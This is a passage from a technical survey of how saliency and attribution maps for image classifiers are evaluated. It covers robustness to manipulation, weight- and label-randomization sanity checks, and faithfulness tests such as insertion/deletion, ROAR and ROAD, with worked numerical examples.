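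The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, the researchers changed a picture of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat picture. They tested six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each method. The new maps closely resembled their targets, no predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

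"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" attributes the instability of gradient maps to curvature. All the images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. The surface of a ReLU network has kinks, where the gradient turns abruptly. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing the map removes these kinks, and in the paper's experiments it largely restored maps that small changes to the image had altered. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect.

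Removal-based scores are easier to bound than gradients. Suppose the output never changes by more than *L* times the size of a change to the image. A proof by Lin and colleagues implies that, with a fixed fill colour, an exact occlusion score or Shapley value changes by at most 2*L* times that size, and a RISE score by at most *L* times. The gradient has no such guarantee, because a function's slope can change suddenly even when its steepness is limited. The guarantee may be weak in practice, since *L* can be large for a deep network. Scores estimated from random masks also vary between runs.

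### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps change when only the encoding of the image does. A unit in the first layer computes *w* · *x* + *b*. If a programmer adds a constant *m* to the input and replaces *b* with *b* − *w* · *m*, the unit's output stays the same:

*w* · (*x* + *m*) + *b* − *w* · *m* = *w* · *x* + *b*

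If a single pixel has value 0.8 and weight 5, and *b* = 0, the output is 5 × 0.8 = 4. With *m* = −1, the pixel becomes −0.2, *b* becomes 5, and the output is still 4. The gradient is 5 in both cases, but gradient times input falls from 4 to −1.

Researchers trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits, then shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Both versions of the network were 98.3 percent accurate. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but the maps changed for gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gave the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted along with the image.

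This baseline also failed when the added constant was a pattern instead of a single number. For one digit, Kindermans and colleagues calculated a pattern that would make a cat appear in the gradient times input map. They limited the pattern's values to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps of most of the contribution methods they tested. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its baseline from the statistics of the data, was unaffected.

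These results are less damaging than the cat example suggests. In the range −1 to 0, the value 0 means white, so a baseline of zero compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one. As with the brightened image in the previous section, shifting the baseline by the same constant or pattern restores the original integrated gradients scores. The test does show that a viewer must know how the software encoded the image to interpret a score relative to "zero". Kindermans and colleagues note that suitable normalization of the data would have fixed many of the failures, but would not work for every possible transformation.

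### Retrained models

Two training runs can produce networks with nearly the same outputs but different maps, because similar outputs do not ensure similar gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000*x*) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1.

The problem is worse if the networks agree only on real photographs. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy a thin region among them. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function's outputs inside such a region do not constrain its slopes in directions leading out of the region. Two networks could therefore agree on every real photograph and still have very different gradient maps.

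Lin and colleagues limit how much removal-based scores can differ between similar models. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every possible input, their occlusion scores and Shapley values differ by at most 2ε. As with models that match exactly, the outputs only have to be close on realistic images if the method averages over realistic fillings. None of these theorems gives the typical difference between the maps from two ordinary training runs.

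### Whether the map or the model is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an unstable map, including those in their own results, may accurately describe an unstable function. After the attack, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at a slightly different image, so on this view the fragility is in the network.

Changing the network can make its maps more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reduces curvature during training by keeping the weights small, replacing ReLUs with a smooth function, and penalizing large second derivatives. Small changes to the image then barely changed the gradient map. Networks trained to resist small changes also tend to have more readable maps, and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this holds for robust networks in general, not only those trained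 that way.

The defence is correct for the gradient, but the gradient does not answer every question well. In the max(*x*₁, *x*₂) example, both gradient maps are correct, but neither shows that the two pixels are almost equally bright and that a small change could reverse which is brighter. A viewer who wants to know what in the photograph led to the prediction learns little from a map that stops being accurate after an invisible change.

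Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine detail in a gradient helps predict the output. They removed it and used the rest to estimate how small changes to the image would affect the output. The estimates were nearly as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a shuffled gradient or none at all. Their conclusion that the detail is uninformative noise goes too far, because a small change shaped like the removed detail would still move the logit, while the filtered gradient would predict no movement. The detail describes a real sensitivity, but it mattered little for the changes they tested.

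### Certified pixel scores

Tests with noise or attacks can find instability but cannot rule it out. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for individual pixels that works with any attribution method. The procedure makes 100 copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and computes a map for each copy. In every map, it labels the top *K* percent of pixels 1 and the rest 0. If a pixel gets the same label in clearly more than a share τ of the copies, the procedure certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains. With τ = 0.75, a pixel in the top group in 99 copies gets a certified 1, while one in the top group in 60 copies gets no label.

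The certified label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The size of a move is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, *R* is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Because the program estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

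Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 images, using five ImageNet models (four convolutional networks and a vision transformer). They did not test LRP or one other method on the transformer. When the methods scored pixels directly, RISE had the most certified pixels, LRP came second, and the other backward-pass methods had almost none. RISE uses coarse masks, built here on a 6 by 6 grid, which give nearby pixels similar scores, so much of its stability is the stability of whole regions.

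RISE does less well in a test by Muzellec and colleagues, who measured the distance between a ResNet-50's maps before and after adding noise to the image. The distance was 0.55 for RISE, 0.67 for the plain gradient and 0.22 for SmoothGrad. This test compares the scores in two single maps, whereas certification compares labels after a vote over many noisy copies. A certificate therefore applies to the result of that vote, not to the original map or the size of any score.

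The guaranteed distance is also small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which developed the underlying technique for class predictions, notes that a distance of 1 can change one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.10 allows one value to change by about 25 out of 255. Ghorbani and colleagues' random changes of 8 to every value amount to a distance of about 12, which is about 120 times the guaranteed distance.

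A certificate also does not show that a pixel matters to the model. A rule that marked the upper half of every image would get a certificate for every pixel without using the model. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem when they computed gradients at the last spatial layer of the convolutional networks and enlarged them to image size. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation then had the highest share of certified pixels. But when the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and asked for the map of one class, these methods' certified pixels fell in the photograph of that class no more often than chance. Both methods produced almost the same grid pattern for every image, which the researchers attribute to max-pooling.

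## Whether a map depends on what the model has learned

A map can be stable and look sensible even if the method that produced it hardly uses the model. If a map for "gazelle" highlights the grass, either the model relied on the grass or the method is faulty. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people can't tell which is the case.

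Randomization tests replace this visual judgement with an experiment. Researchers destroy some of what a model has learned, compute the map again and check whether it has changed. If it hasn't, the map can't have depended on what they destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. One scrambles the network's weights, and the other trains the network on scrambled labels.

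### Scrambling the weights

The weight test starts with a map from the trained network. A program replaces the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image. It then randomizes the layer below as well, and continues down until every weight is random. In a second version, the program randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

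Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They scrambled Inception v3 in 17 steps. They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the scores, one keeping their signs and one using their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth, HOG similarity, compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. All four measures were close to 0 when they compared gradient maps with random noise.

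The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as more of the network's layers were made random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps did not change on any network, however many layers were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map as it did for a network with completely random weights.

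The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly argued in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs.

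An invented example with four pixels shows how both results can be true of the same maps.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | −3 | −2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | +1 | +3 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Gradient times input, scrambled | 0 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The two sets of gradients have little in common. After the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values, the pixels rank D, C, B, A by absolute score in both networks, so the rank correlation of the absolute scores is 1. The rank correlation of the signed scores is only 0.2. A map of absolute scores mostly shows the brightness of the photograph.

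### Scrambling the labels

The second test changes what the network can learn, rather than altering its weights directly. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8, and trained a new network until it gave more than 95 percent of these images their shuffled labels. These labels follow no pattern, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

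The researchers ran this test only on the digits and the clothing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the highlights in Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps kept the shape of the digit, though many of the signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

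*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the label test on digits with two versions of integrated gradients. The version that multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline gave maps that kept the structure of the digit. The version without this multiplication gave maps that looked random, so the outline in the first version's maps came from the image.

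However, a digit visible in the map is weak evidence that the attribution method is faulty. The background is black in almost every MNIST image, so even a network that has memorized random labels has to use the strokes to tell images apart. A map that highlights the strokes could therefore be correct both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. The signs of the attributions are more informative, because they show whether a stroke counts for or against a class.

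### Edge detectors and redrawn images

An edge detector is a filter that marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier or training data, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance, which was strongest for guided backpropagation and its variants. When they blacked out everything in an image except its edges, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same.

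The resemblance is misleading because edges often outline the object the model named. A viewer who expects the model to have relied on the bird in an image sees the bird's outline and takes it as confirmation.

Part of the explanation is in the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, a pixel's gradient is

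∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼ

The sum runs over the nine positions of the filter that include the pixel. *w*ⱼ is the weight that multiplies the pixel at position *j*, and *a*ⱼ is 1 if the ReLU there is on and 0 if it is off. In an area of even colour, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, different ReLUs are on, so the gradient changes. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

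Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2018 theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. Under certain conditions, replacing the model's weights with new random ones does not change the method's map.

A network with one layer of many random filters shows how this can happen. Let *x* be the list of pixel values in one patch of the image, and let each filter's weights come from a standard normal distribution. A filter's ReLU is on if the weights times the pixel values add up to a positive number, which is more likely if the filter resembles the patch. The average of the filters that are on is

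√(2/π) × *x*/‖*x*‖ ≈ 0.8 × *x*/‖*x*‖

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Each filter is random, but their average is a scaled copy of the patch.

The backward pass multiplies each of these filters by the number that arrives from the layer above and adds up the results. In a random network, those numbers are negative as often as positive, so in the plain gradient the copies of the patch cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative numbers, so the copies add up and the patch reappears in the map, even with new random weights.

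### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may stay the same because of the task rather than the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and many ImageNet photographs show one centred object. If a random network also responds to the only object in the image, its correct map may look like the trained network's. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images researchers test it on.

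Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image than a random network would. They compared only the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which had given opposite results in the original test.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, the guided backpropagation maps from this network and from one with random weights were clearly different. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit, and both reached 99 percent accuracy on new images. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to classify.

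The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. Each pair joined a picture from one group of five classes, such as "espresso", to a picture from another group, such as "baboon", and the correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map gave positive scores only to the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet but not on the pairs covered both photographs.

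These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the differences between the maps are large. The results are also compatible with the theory that the method redraws its input, if training on the pairs stops the baboon's half from influencing the output, because the method would then redraw only the other half. The map could therefore show which object a network uses but reveal little about what the network responds to within that object.

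Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't justify using guided backpropagation on the networks where it failed the test. It would still produce the same map for the bone X-ray model if the model had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose maps don't depend on it, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better, since both passed it on their tasks.

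### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues investigated why two kinds of test disagree. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly in tests that scramble the model's weights, but did better than gradient methods in tests that cover parts of the image, which the next section describes. One reason they found is that the usual similarity measure gives noisy maps better scores.

For two patches *A* and *B*, taken from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

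SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + *C*₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + *C*₁) × (2σ_AB + *C*₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*₂)

Here μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If the two patches have the same average and variance and the constants are negligible, SSIM is the correlation between them. A method that drew a new map of random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0, so its SSIM would be close to 0. In the weight test, where low similarity counts as good, this meaningless method would get almost the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose expected covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM.

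Noise can also improve the score of a useful method. Suppose its maps before and after scrambling have a correlation of 0.5. If someone adds independent noise to both, with the same variance as the original scores, the correlation falls to 0.25, and the method seems twice as sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are already noisy, so noise may explain part of the plain gradient's low similarity.

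Smooth maps can have the opposite problem. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues measured about as high an SSIM for Grad-CAM as for guided backpropagation. They counted Grad-CAM as a pass because of how its maps changed, but a ranking based on SSIM alone would have put it among the failures.

### What scrambling leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also object that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after scrambling, which makes the two maps similar.

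In one experiment, researchers kept VGG-16 as trained up to layer 12, randomized the layers above it in five different ways, and computed LRP maps. A lake and some grass received little relevance in every map. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a ball stood out both before and after randomization. A map that explained only the activations at layer 12 showed a similar pattern, so some of the agreement evidently came from the layers that still had their trained weights.

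Large activations also tend to stay important when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations and feed the same unit through random weights, but one group's activations are ten times as strong. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is larger at most about 3 percent of the time. Parts of the image with strong activations will therefore usually dominate the map, even with random weights.

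In residual networks, scrambling a layer may not change even the output much, because the skip connections carry activations past that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated. The LRP map also barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A nearly unchanged map was correct in this case, and a method whose map changed completely would have been less faithful.

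This argument explains why a good map might change only partly when some layers are randomized. It is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, which gave the same map even after every layer was randomized. Binder and colleagues don't dispute the principle behind the test, but they recommend using it only to check whether randomizing layers changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

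Binder and colleagues suggest two repairs: comparing the maps only at pixels to which the untouched layers respond, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that both are hard to define in general and would need adapting to each architecture. They also suggest scrambling the layers from the bottom up, which would destroy the strong activations first.

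Hedström and colleagues proposed two other revisions in 2024. The smooth version averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image before comparing the models, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures complexity by the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many different values. A random network has learned no structure, so its map should be more disordered than the trained network's.

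The efficient version doesn't reward pure noise, because a map that was already noise can't become much more disordered. But it tests whether the map becomes more complex rather than whether it changes, so it can miss a method's dependence on the weights. The maps before and after randomization can highlight entirely different places and be equally complex. Complexity could also rise just because random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests.

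### Three uses in 2026

Researchers still run the weight test when they introduce a method, but they differ in which layers they scramble and which measures they use to compare the maps. Trędowicz and colleagues ran it on SEAMS, their method for finding a sufficient part of the image, because its masks can look like the output of an edge detector. They scrambled every weight and recomputed the masks for 100 ImageNet photographs. The original and recomputed masks had a correlation of 0.278 and an overlap of 0.042, where 1 means complete overlap.

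Noise is unlikely to explain these low figures. SEAMS starts from random choices, but when Trędowicz and colleagues repeated it on the same trained network, the masks had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so most of the change must have come from the weights. The remaining correlation of 0.278 may partly reflect features of the photograph that attract any network's mask, since it is close to the 0.27 they found between class-probability masks from two different trained architectures.

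When Zimmermann and Loho scrambled only the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps from their method, SplitLRP, hardly changed. SplitLRP applies LRP after the rewriting described earlier, which leaves no negative weights. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity at least 0.99, though SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. They attribute the insensitivity to the non-negative weights, which make the numbers in the backward pass grow so large that changes in the last layers have little effect.

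Non-negative weights can also hide the effect of the upper layers in another way. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the split is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer, 0.56 to 0.44 after two and 0.52 to 0.48 after three. Starting from the right unit gives nearly the same split after three layers. Without negative weights to preserve the contrast, the starting point soon has little effect. If SplitLRP behaves this way, its maps for two different classes should also be hard to tell apart, because the classes differ only in where the relevance starts.

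The result of this experiment also depends on the similarity measure. Zimmermann and Loho conclude that their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, depend on the learned weights more than any existing method they tested, which is true by SSIM. But by HOG similarity, the plain gradient's maps changed far more (a similarity of 0.19) than SplitCAM's (0.72 to 0.80), and by rank correlation, gradient times input changed more than either.

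The third example, from *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), is a small vision transformer for medical images, designed to produce its own map. The model computes evidence for each class in each of 196 patches, and the logit is a weighted combination of the average evidence at two stages. Angelakis scrambled all the weights and compared the maps from before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. The last column of the table gives the share of the top tenth of patches that stayed in the top tenth, which would be about 0.10 for two unrelated maps.

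| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

After scrambling, the top patches in the model's own map overlap with the original top patches only about as much as expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps is still misleadingly close to 1 because every score is positive and most are nearly equal. For example, if two patches score 1.1 and 0.9 in one map and 0.9 and 1.1 in the other, the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though their order is reversed.

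Angelakis explains this problem and warns against relying on cosine similarity alone, but also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive to the weights on all four measures. The table doesn't support that, because integrated gradients has the lowest cosine similarity but its top patches overlap more than those of any other method except attention rollout. With only 28 images, small differences between the methods mean little.

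### What a pass and a fail allow someone to conclude

Passing this test shows that the map changes when the weights or labels do, which rules out a method that works like an edge detector. It doesn't show that the highlighted pixels affect the model's output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far in taking low similarity after scrambling as a sign that its maps highlight what the model sees, since pure noise would also have produced low similarity. The plain gradient passes too, even though it gives a score of zero to a feature whose effect has saturated.

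To rule out noise, a researcher can run the method again on the unchanged model, as Trędowicz and colleagues did with SEAMS. If the two maps differ as much as maps from the trained model and a copy with scrambled weights, the test provides no evidence about whether the maps depend on the weights.

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass, but only about the network, images and layers tested. If scrambling the weights completely changes the model's behaviour but leaves the map unchanged, the map can't help anyone find a shortcut or bug that arose in training, because a network without that training would have given the same map. Adebayo and colleagues reject such a method only for tasks that need the information it ignores. They leave open whether it could be useful for studying the architecture, which scrambling doesn't alter.

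Before blaming the method, a researcher should check that scrambling changed the logits and that the comparison kept the signs if the map displays them. The images should also contain more than one thing a network could use. A partial test supports only a limited conclusion. For example, the SplitLRP result counts against using its maps to explain why VGG-16 predicted one class rather than another, which the last layers determine, but it doesn't show whether the maps depend on what the earlier layers learned.

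## Whether a map is faithful to the model's behaviour

A map can depend on what the model has learned and still highlight pixels that barely affect the output. To check for this, researchers remove pixels and run the model again. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, states that an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. By this standard, a map is faithful if removing its highest-scoring pixels changes the output the most.

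### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests in the same paper as RISE. In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels from highest to lowest score, replaces the top few with a filling such as black, runs the model and records the probability of the class. It repeats this with the next few pixels until none of the original image is left. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts from the filled image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) note in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the usual filling is black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

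Suppose an image has four regions of equal size, a map ranks them A, B, C, D, and both tests use the same filling. The table gives invented probabilities for the class.

| Regions deleted or inserted | None | A | A, B | A, B, C | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it adds ¼ times the average of the values at its start and end to the area. The deletion area is ¼ × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325. If the map had ranked the regions in reverse, the two areas would have swapped, to 0.70 for deletion and 0.325 for insertion.

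The areas depend only on the ranking of the pixels. A map with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the tests cannot show whether a pixel with twice the score matters twice as much. Møller and colleagues add that a single ranking can be the best at every step only if the best set of *n* pixels always lies inside the best set of *n* + 1. For example, if a dog's nose is the best single region but its two ears together are better than any pair that includes the nose, no ranking can be the best at both sizes.

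### Images with holes

An image with half of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may drop because the image looks strange, even if the missing pixels contained no evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there, although the first network could not use it.

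The tests are still used despite this. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports insertion and deletion results for its new method but acknowledges that the tests are imperfect because they use inputs the model did not encounter in training.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues test maps with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each, such as the top 50 percent, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, low accuracy suggests that the map had found the informative pixels.

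On three datasets, the researchers compared 18 variants of attribution methods with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge filter. The table gives some of the accuracies for Food 101, a set of food photographs on which the network reaches 84.5 percent with no pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
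| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad, gradients squared before averaging | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than random, although guided backpropagation was slightly better when only 10 percent of the pixels were missing. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than the controls.

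The poor result comes partly from ranking pixels by their signed scores. If three pixels have gradients of +3, 0 and −3, a signed ranking removes the +3 pixel early and keeps the −3 pixel until the end, even though the output is equally sensitive to both. This may be why ordinary SmoothGrad did so badly. Squaring the scores before ranking the pixels made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

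ROAR takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. A deeper problem is that the map explains the original network, while ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Suppose a network recognises horses by a watermark, and a faithful map highlights the watermark. Without the watermark, a new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a good ranking, and they remove several different shares of the pixels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once all the redundant evidence is gone.

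The ROAR paper's demonstration with artificial data shows the same gap between the model and the data. It uses a linear model with 16 inputs, only four of which contain information about the label. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until they began to remove the informative inputs, which they count as a success for ROAR. But the 12 inputs are suppressor variables: they share noise with the other four, and the original model relied on them, so removing them harms it. ROAR's result was therefore correct about which inputs contain information about the label, but wrong about which inputs the model used.

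### What the shape of a hole gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes. Suppose the label is the side of the image an object is on, left or right. A good map marks the object, so the program blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can infer the label from the position of the blank area, and the good map again scores badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the masks, which show where the holes are but contain no pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images.

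They split the information that a filled image *x*′ contains about the class *C* into three parts, where *M* is the mask:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

*I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask reveals by itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. If every hole is plainly visible, the third term is zero and all the information the mask reveals is included in the result.

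Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the missing pixels so that they are hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. For example, if the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel's value is 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

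The researchers tested the new filling by ranking eight attribution methods in two ways, removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the network was retrained, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference with the new filling, as rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips retraining, so it tests the original network and takes less than 1 percent of ROAR's computing time.

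As with inpainting, the drawback is that filling in the removed pixels can repair the image. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a single missing pixel is restored almost unchanged, while the middle of a large hole becomes a smooth blur. A map that highlights scattered pixels may score badly because the filling restores most of what was removed. Agreement between the two removal orders also doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

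*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model instead of retraining it from scratch. In its experiments, this made altered images less of a problem and was a better test of explanations than earlier ones. However, it needs training data, and, as with retraining, the fine-tuned network is not quite the one that the map explains.

### Why blurred maps do better

ROAR and ROAD results also depend on whether a map's highlights are compact or scattered. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two random rankings on photographs of birds, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle. Neither ranking used the model, yet with half of each image removed, retrained accuracy was 71 percent for the scattered pixels and 28 percent for the rectangle.

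They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods and controls. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported this effect for its own method, whose ROAR result rose to the level of Grad-CAM's after smoothing.

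Song and colleagues prove that a map can get a better ROAR result while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two random pixels and its label always equals the first. A faithful map would mark the first pixel for a model that uses it, and the second for a badly trained model that relies on the second. A rule that always marks the first pixel does better in ROAR, because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label, but its map is the same for every model.

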